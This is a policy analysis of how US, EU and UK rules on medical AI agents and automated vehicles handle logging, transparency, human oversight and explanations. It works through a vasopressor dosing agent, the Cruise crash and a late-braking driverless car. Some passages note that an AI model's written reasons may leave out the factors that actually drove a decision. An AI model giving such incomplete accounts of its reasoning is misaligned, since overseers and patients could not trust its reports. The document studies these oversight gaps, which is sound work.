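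A separate federal rule covers the software that hospitals use for patient records. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool with this software had to give users access to 31 items of information to keep the software certified. These items include the tool's intended use, its training data, and measures of its validity and fairness. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a deregulation package. Hospitals that want the information would therefore be safer requiring it in their contracts.

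States have concentrated more on human review. By the end of 2025, 21 states had passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare, according to an overview on Mondaq, a legal news site. California's SB 1120 bars health plans from relying on an algorithm alone to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and requires human clinical review. Illinois's HB 1806 prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in behavioural health, or from generating treatment plans without a licensed professional's review and approval.

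Another California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to tell patients when AI has generated a message about their clinical information and to explain how to contact a human. None of these laws requires the AI to give its reasons. Their future is uncertain, because a December 2025 White House order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs treatment. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including deciding how urgently emergency patients need care.

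This distinction determines when the high-risk rules apply. Under the 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus, the general date is 2 December 2027, and the date for high-risk systems integrated into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to a Mondaq article on the Act. Medical devices are on the Act's list of regulated products, so the later date applies to a dosing agent. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a separate revision of device law that would move medical devices to a part of that list where most of the high-risk duties wouldn't apply directly. If that became law, devices would need equivalent duties under their own rules.

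Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life. Makers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. A dosing agent's log might therefore contain its recommendation but not everything needed to rerun the decision. If a family complained after a year, the hospital might already have lawfully deleted the log, although the patient's notes would remain.

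Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. That wording seems to allow an agent that can provide little such information, as long as its maker discloses this. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare.

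Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask the organisation using a system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only to decisions based on Annex III systems (except those for critical infrastructure) that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harmed their health, safety or rights. A patient who waited too long because of an emergency triage agent could use this right, but one who received the wrong dose because of a dosing agent probably couldn't,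 unless that agent also fell under Annex III.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a hospital's chatbot but adds little for an agent that advises only doctors. On the same date, authorities began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, whose developers have to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. Once the high-risk duties apply, breaching them can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

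### The UK's recommendations

The UK set up a National Commission to advise the government on a future framework for AI in healthcare, including accountability and transparency, as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) explains. It was published by the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The Commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October. This changes no law immediately, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) stresses.

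Recommendations 35 to 44 concern trust, transparency and predictability, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Recommendation 37 is that the MHRA should communicate safety concerns clearly to the public. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that others are for more transparency about the use of AI in care and more transparency for device users. To give users this information, makers may have to supply model cards and "dynamic labelling" that covers performance, limitations and updates, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

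Patients told the Commission that they want to know when AI plays a part in their care. The government has committed to keeping them informed and to building a public tool for searching reports of adverse medical device incidents, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). People who responded to the MHRA's earlier call for evidence had also asked for clearer information on how AI systems generate their recommendations. The commitments partly meet that request, but telling a patient that a hospital used AI is much easier than explaining why the AI recommended a particular treatment.

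The MHRA plans to publish further guidance on transparency measures and on general-purpose models inside regulated products, most of it in 2027. For now, makers must document evidence that their products meet the essential requirements of the 2002 regulations. HTN reports that many makers place their own AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and that the Commission thinks some of these may need more oversight than self-registration.

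The Commission also worries about "liability sinks", where doctors and hospitals take the blame for errors caused partly by an AI system or by how others designed the wider service. It recommends contracts that divide responsibility for risk controls between makers and healthcare providers. It refers to work under way elsewhere on the broader question of liability.

### One vasopressor dose under three sets of rules

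Suppose a hospital buys an agent built on a language model to advise on vasopressor doses. A sensor in an artery continuously measures the blood pressure of a patient with septic shock. The agent recommends raising the patient's dose by half and explains in writing that the pressure has stayed below 65 mmHg despite two litres of fluid.

In the United States, the agent fails the first criterion for exemption because it analyses a continuous signal. It fails the third because it proposes one specific dose when others might be appropriate. The maker could try to fix both problems by having nurses type in single readings and by offering several doses to choose from. But the agent would still fail the fourth criterion because septic shock is urgent. In one of its examples, the FDA classifies a similar program, which recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin, as a device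 for the same reason.

The table sets out the main documents that each set of rules would require.

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| US, now | Evidence for the FDA that the agent is safe and effective; instructions for use; reports of deaths and serious injuries | Reports of deaths and serious injuries linked to the agent |
| EU, now | Clinical evaluation and technical file; reports of serious incidents | Depends mainly on national law |
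| EU, from 2 August 2028 | In addition, logs, declared accuracy, guidance on interpreting the output, and oversight measures | Arrangements for trained overseers, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |
| UK, now | Evidence that the agent meets the essential requirements; reports of serious incidents | For the NHS in England, a safety case and a log of hazards |
| UK, if the recommendations become rules | Probably a model card, regular performance reports and a plan for updates | Probably a readiness check, a contract covering risk controls, and information for patients |

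None of these documents has to state what caused the agent to propose this dose. The doctor records her own reasons in the patient's notes, as she would without the agent. If she writes only that she followed the agent's advice, an investigator will learn very little from the notes.

A cautious hospital would store more than the rules require: the agent's full input, its exact version, the dose it proposed, its written reason and the dose the doctor gave. Investigators could then rerun the agent with one fact changed to test whether that fact influenced the proposed dose. If the agent runs on its maker's servers, the hospital would need a contract requiring the maker to keep the old version.

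### Duties that nobody can be sure of meeting

The FDA's demand for the key variables behind a recommendation is manageable for an agent with 17 inputs. Its maker can vary each input in turn and list those that change the dose, although testing combinations of inputs takes more work. Thousands of details could influence a language model that reads ten years of notes, and no current method can guarantee that its written explanation includes the ones that did.

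Human oversight has a similar problem. A maker can warn doctors about automation bias and add a button for rejecting a dose, and a hospital can train its staff, but neither can guarantee that a tired doctor will spot a wrong dose. Even physicians who had taken a course on AI reasoned worse after seeing ChatGPT advice with planted mistakes. Article 14 partly allows for this by referring to the interpretation tools and methods "available", so a hospital could comply with it while its doctors still accepted most of the agent's mistakes. Only a test with known errors would show whether the oversight worked.

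Article 86 could lead hospitals to give explanations they can't verify. Suppose a triage agent places a woman with chest pain in the slow queue, and she asks why. The hospital can truthfully describe the agent's role and what the nurse considered. But if it also repeats the agent's statement that the pain seemed muscular, it may give her a false reason. Rerunning the case without her age or sex might reveal a factor the agent didn't mention, but it couldn't rule out every other factor.

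An earlier UK recommendation was that makers should state how far the basis of a device's output is interpretable and open to questioning. The government accepted it in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. A maker can comply even if its device is hard to interpret. For example, the maker of the vasopressor agent might report that altering one fact changed the dose in 500 test cases, and that the agent's written reason mentioned that fact in 300 of them. A doctor who read this would know not to treat the agent's reasons as a complete account of how it chose the dose.

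## What transport rules require

Transport rules mainly require companies to keep records, report crashes and document why they consider a vehicle safe. They seldom require anyone to explain a single decision, such as why a car braked late. Some of the most detailed rules are not yet law.

| Rule | What it covers | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Safety case, management audit, in-service reports, data recorder | Not in force before late January 2027 |
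| UN Regulation 157 | Data recorder for cars that keep their lane without the driver's help | Binding in countries that apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | Binding |
| US Standing General Order | Crash reports | Binding on the companies it names |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Authorisation, monitoring, investigation | Passed, but the full system is due in late 2027 |
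| British safety principles | How a self-driving vehicle should behave | Draft |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Logs, transparency, human oversight | Reach vehicles and aircraft only through other rules |
| European aviation rules on trustworthy AI | Explainability, oversight, assurance | Proposed |

### The UN regulation and its safety case

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules voted for new regulations on automated driving (UN News, 2026). The vote did not make them binding. Countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals have six months to object, under a legal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but delay applying it.

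The United States is outside that agreement but belongs to another, for which the forum prepared a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.)

The core of the UN regulation is the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for cyclists who emerge from side roads. It would then submit the results of 10,000 simulated encounters and 50 on a test track, and argue that its simulator reproduces such encounters accurately. An assessor can question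 any part of this, such as whether the simulations include cyclists riding at night without lights.

The manufacturer must also run and have audited a safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. After sale, it must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance. The vehicles must be at least as safe as those driven by a competent and careful human. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects regulatory documents, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict tests with a pass mark.

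This approach suits systems that learn from data, because a developer could train a car to pass a fixed set of tests without making it safer in other situations. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer writes the argument and supplies most of the evidence. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible.

A safety case covers the car's general behaviour, so a manufacturer can complete one without showing how the car reached any particular decision. But if the manufacturer cites the car's written reasoning as evidence of safety, the assessor should ask for a text-replacement test like the one Nguyen and colleagues ran.

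*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports from vehicles in service.

### What the data recorder stores

Cars have carried event data recorders for years. These save a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash, but they were not designed to show what an automated system was doing. A newer device, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), records some of that information. UN Regulation 157 already requires one, and the new UN regulation would extend the requirement to other automated vehicles.

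GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* distinguishes two kinds of data. The recorder always logs certain events and their times, such as when the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state. When an event such as a collision triggers it, the recorder also saves a continuous stream of data about the vehicle's motion and sensors.

A proposed correction to the new regulation would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The working group had accepted it by May 2026, according to a GlobalAutoRegs status report. Seven seconds would have covered the whole timeline of the Tempe crash, but images alone wouldn't have shown the system's changing classifications of the woman.

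The event log is better evidence of who was driving than of why the car acted as it did. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, gives the example of a crash in which the log shows that the automated system was in control. Legal responsibility would then lie with the manufacturer, or in Great Britain with the company authorised to answer for the vehicle, rather than with the person on board.

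Investigators also have to be able to read the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that recorder data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the car or on a company's server. Otherwise, operators of driverless fleets would control both the records and the software needed to open them.

### Crash reports in the United States

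US federal law doesn't require a company to get approval for an automated driving system before putting it on the road. The regulator, NHTSA, learns about problems largely from crash reports, which its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires named manufacturers and operators to submit. This latest version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation.

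A company has to report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds and the crash had certain outcomes. Those listed in PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* include deaths, hospital treatment and airbag deployments. The 30-second window means a company can't avoid a report when the system switches itself off just before impact. The company has five days to report serious crashes, up from one day in earlier versions of the order.

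The 2025 amendment also removed the requirement to report some crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which need a human to keep watching the road. Companies no longer have to report such a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. The consumer organisation objected that regulators would have less data. In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending and modifying the reporting, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reports essential to the agency's work.

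A crash report includes the company's own description of what happened. The order doesn't require the company to establish what caused the car's decision, so the company might submit an accurate report stating only that the car braked and hit a cyclist.

### What Cruise recorded and what it disclosed

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), worsening her injuries.

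The car had recorded video of both the first impact and the dragging. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the data for Cruise, found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore moved out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side impact, when it should have stayed where it was.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate its response, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew before that day's meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA.

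California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, in part because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. Two months later, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

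Better explanations from the car would have done little about this failure, because Cruise already had the facts its regulators needed. Direct access to the recording would have helped, or a rule that a company must describe everything the car did until it finally stopped. The crash is also a reason to record the seconds after a collision as well as those before it.

Explanations might have helped with the engineering fault. If the car had generated a message saying that it was pulling over after a side impact, an engineer could have compared the message with the video and seen the mistake immediately.

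### Great Britain's principles and investigators

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, as CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* notes. The Act sets up three stages of control: approval of the vehicle's technical standards, authorisation to drive itself on British roads, and monitoring once it is in use. The full system is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), which summarises a letter to Parliament's Transport Committee.

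Ministers will judge applications for authorisation partly by a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and took comments on it until September. The draft's ten principles concern what a vehicle does, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The predictability principle requires some transparency, because the vehicle must signal clearly to other road users what it is about to do, but it does not have to explain why.

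The department considered a principle on explainability but left it out, saying that it would fit better in other parts of the rules. Some respondents to an earlier consultation had also suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a mark of good automated driving, and the draft has no principle on that either. One argument for leaving explainability out is that an examiner can watch whether a car slows for a cyclist, but can't tell from the car's explanation alone whether it would slow for the next one. However, the department doesn't say which part of the rules should cover explainability, so it may end up in none of them.

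The draft doesn't set a numerical target for crashes either. The department argues that early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, the same statistical problem that makes rare deaths hard to test for. Ministers must publish a report each year on how the vehicles perform.

The Act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate crashes. Their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to assign blame or liability, an approach long established in aviation. People may be more willing to hand over embarrassing data to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. Separately, the Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which is close to what went wrong at Cruise.

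### How far the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

Under the EU AI Act, AI safety components in cars count as high-risk on the same terms as medical devices. But most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because it lists them in a separate section of its regulated products (Annex I, Section B).

The EU AI Act changes the laws on vehicle approval and aviation. When the Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs, transparency and human oversight. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 13 on transparency until the Commission writes something like it into the vehicle rules. The Commission might do this by amending Regulation 2022/1426, and the new rule could be weaker or more specific than Article 13.

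The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act isn't among the requirements the Commission has to consider, and it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which doesn't include driverless cars. A cyclist injured by a driverless car therefore can't use the Act to find out why the car braked late. The right wouldn't cover a system controlling signals at a junction either, because Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure.

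### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

Aviation regulators have thought more about explanations than road regulators have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in a 2026 paper that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Its guidance on machine learning separates explanations by who needs them and when. It covers "operational explainability" under human factors, and explainability for development and "post-ops" (after operations) under technical assurance.

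Operational explanations are for a pilot or air traffic controller who has to act on the system's output. Suppose an AI tool advises a controller to have an aircraft descend 2,000 feet. The controller needs to know within seconds that another aircraft will cross its path in four minutes, and perhaps how confident the tool is. A full account of the calculation would take too long to read and might distract her from the radar screen.

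An engineer certifying the tool, or an investigator working after an accident, has weeks instead of seconds to examine its advice. That person needs the radar data the tool received, its software version, the options it evaluated and enough recorded detail to reproduce the advice. The guidance treats recording as part of explainability because nobody can explain a decision afterwards if the system didn't save the data behind it.

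Keeping the explanation given to an air traffic controller separate from the data recorded for investigators allows a check that the explanation alone can't provide. If the tool told the controller that another aircraft was in the way, an investigator can use the data to test whether that aircraft affected the advice. The separation also avoids a common mistake among developers of driving models, who often present one sentence as useful to passengers, engineers and investigators alike.

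EASA's proposed AI rules do not bind aircraft makers yet. EASA published the proposal for comment on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*). The proposal would classify systems by how much authority they have, so a tool that only offers advice would face lighter demands than one that acts by itself. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal will connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations (*Navigating the Runway*). Until then, investigators rely on the flight data and cockpit voice recorders that airliners already carry.

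### A driverless car that brakes late

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h when a cyclist rides out of a side road. The car brakes one second before impact and hits the cyclist at about 25 km/h. The car runs on a vision-language-action model, which generated the text "I slow for the cyclist" before it planned the car's path.

| What an investigator might receive | What it would show | Rule that requires it |
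|---|---|---|
| Crash report | Time, place, injuries and the company's description | US order, within five days |
| Event log | The automated system was driving and had not reported a fault | UN Regulation 157 for the cars it covers; the new UN regulation, once in force |
| Motion data | When the brakes came on and how hard | Event data recorder rules in the EU; the new UN regulation, once in force |
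| Camera images | When the cyclist came into view | The new UN regulation, once in force |
| Safety case | What the company had claimed about cyclists, and on what evidence | The new UN regulation, once in force |
| In-service reports | Whether other cars of the same type had braked late | EU Regulation 2022/1426; the new UN regulation, once in force |
| The model's written reasoning | What the model wrote before it braked | None of these rules |

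The camera images and motion data would be enough to show that the car could have stopped. If the cyclist came into view three seconds before impact, he was about 38 metres ahead. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{13.9^2}{2\times 7}\approx 14\text{ metres}$$

to stop from 50 km/h. Even with half a second to react, during which it would travel another 7 metres, the car would have stopped about 17 metres short of him.

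The same data wouldn't show why the car lost those two seconds. The car may have failed to detect the cyclist, it may have detected him but predicted that he would wait, or its path planner may have failed to account for a correct prediction. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the car's internal detections, predictions and planned paths, which the regulator would have to request from the company. An end-to-end model may not produce detections in a form anyone can read.

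In that case, the model's written reasoning could be one of the few readable clues. If the cyclist first appears in it one second before impact, the model probably detected him late, although the text might also have lagged behind the detection. If he first appears three seconds before impact, the investigator should look at how the path was planned.

Storing the driving model's text would take very little space. Alpamayo-R1 produces roughly 200 bytes of text every tenth of a second, so the recorder's 14-second window would hold about 28 kilobytes, much less than one good photograph. But the recorder guidance covers only events, motion, sensors and images, not text from the driving model. The company may keep the text in its own logs for engineering, and regulators with the power to demand documents could then obtain it, but not if the company deleted it or never saved it.
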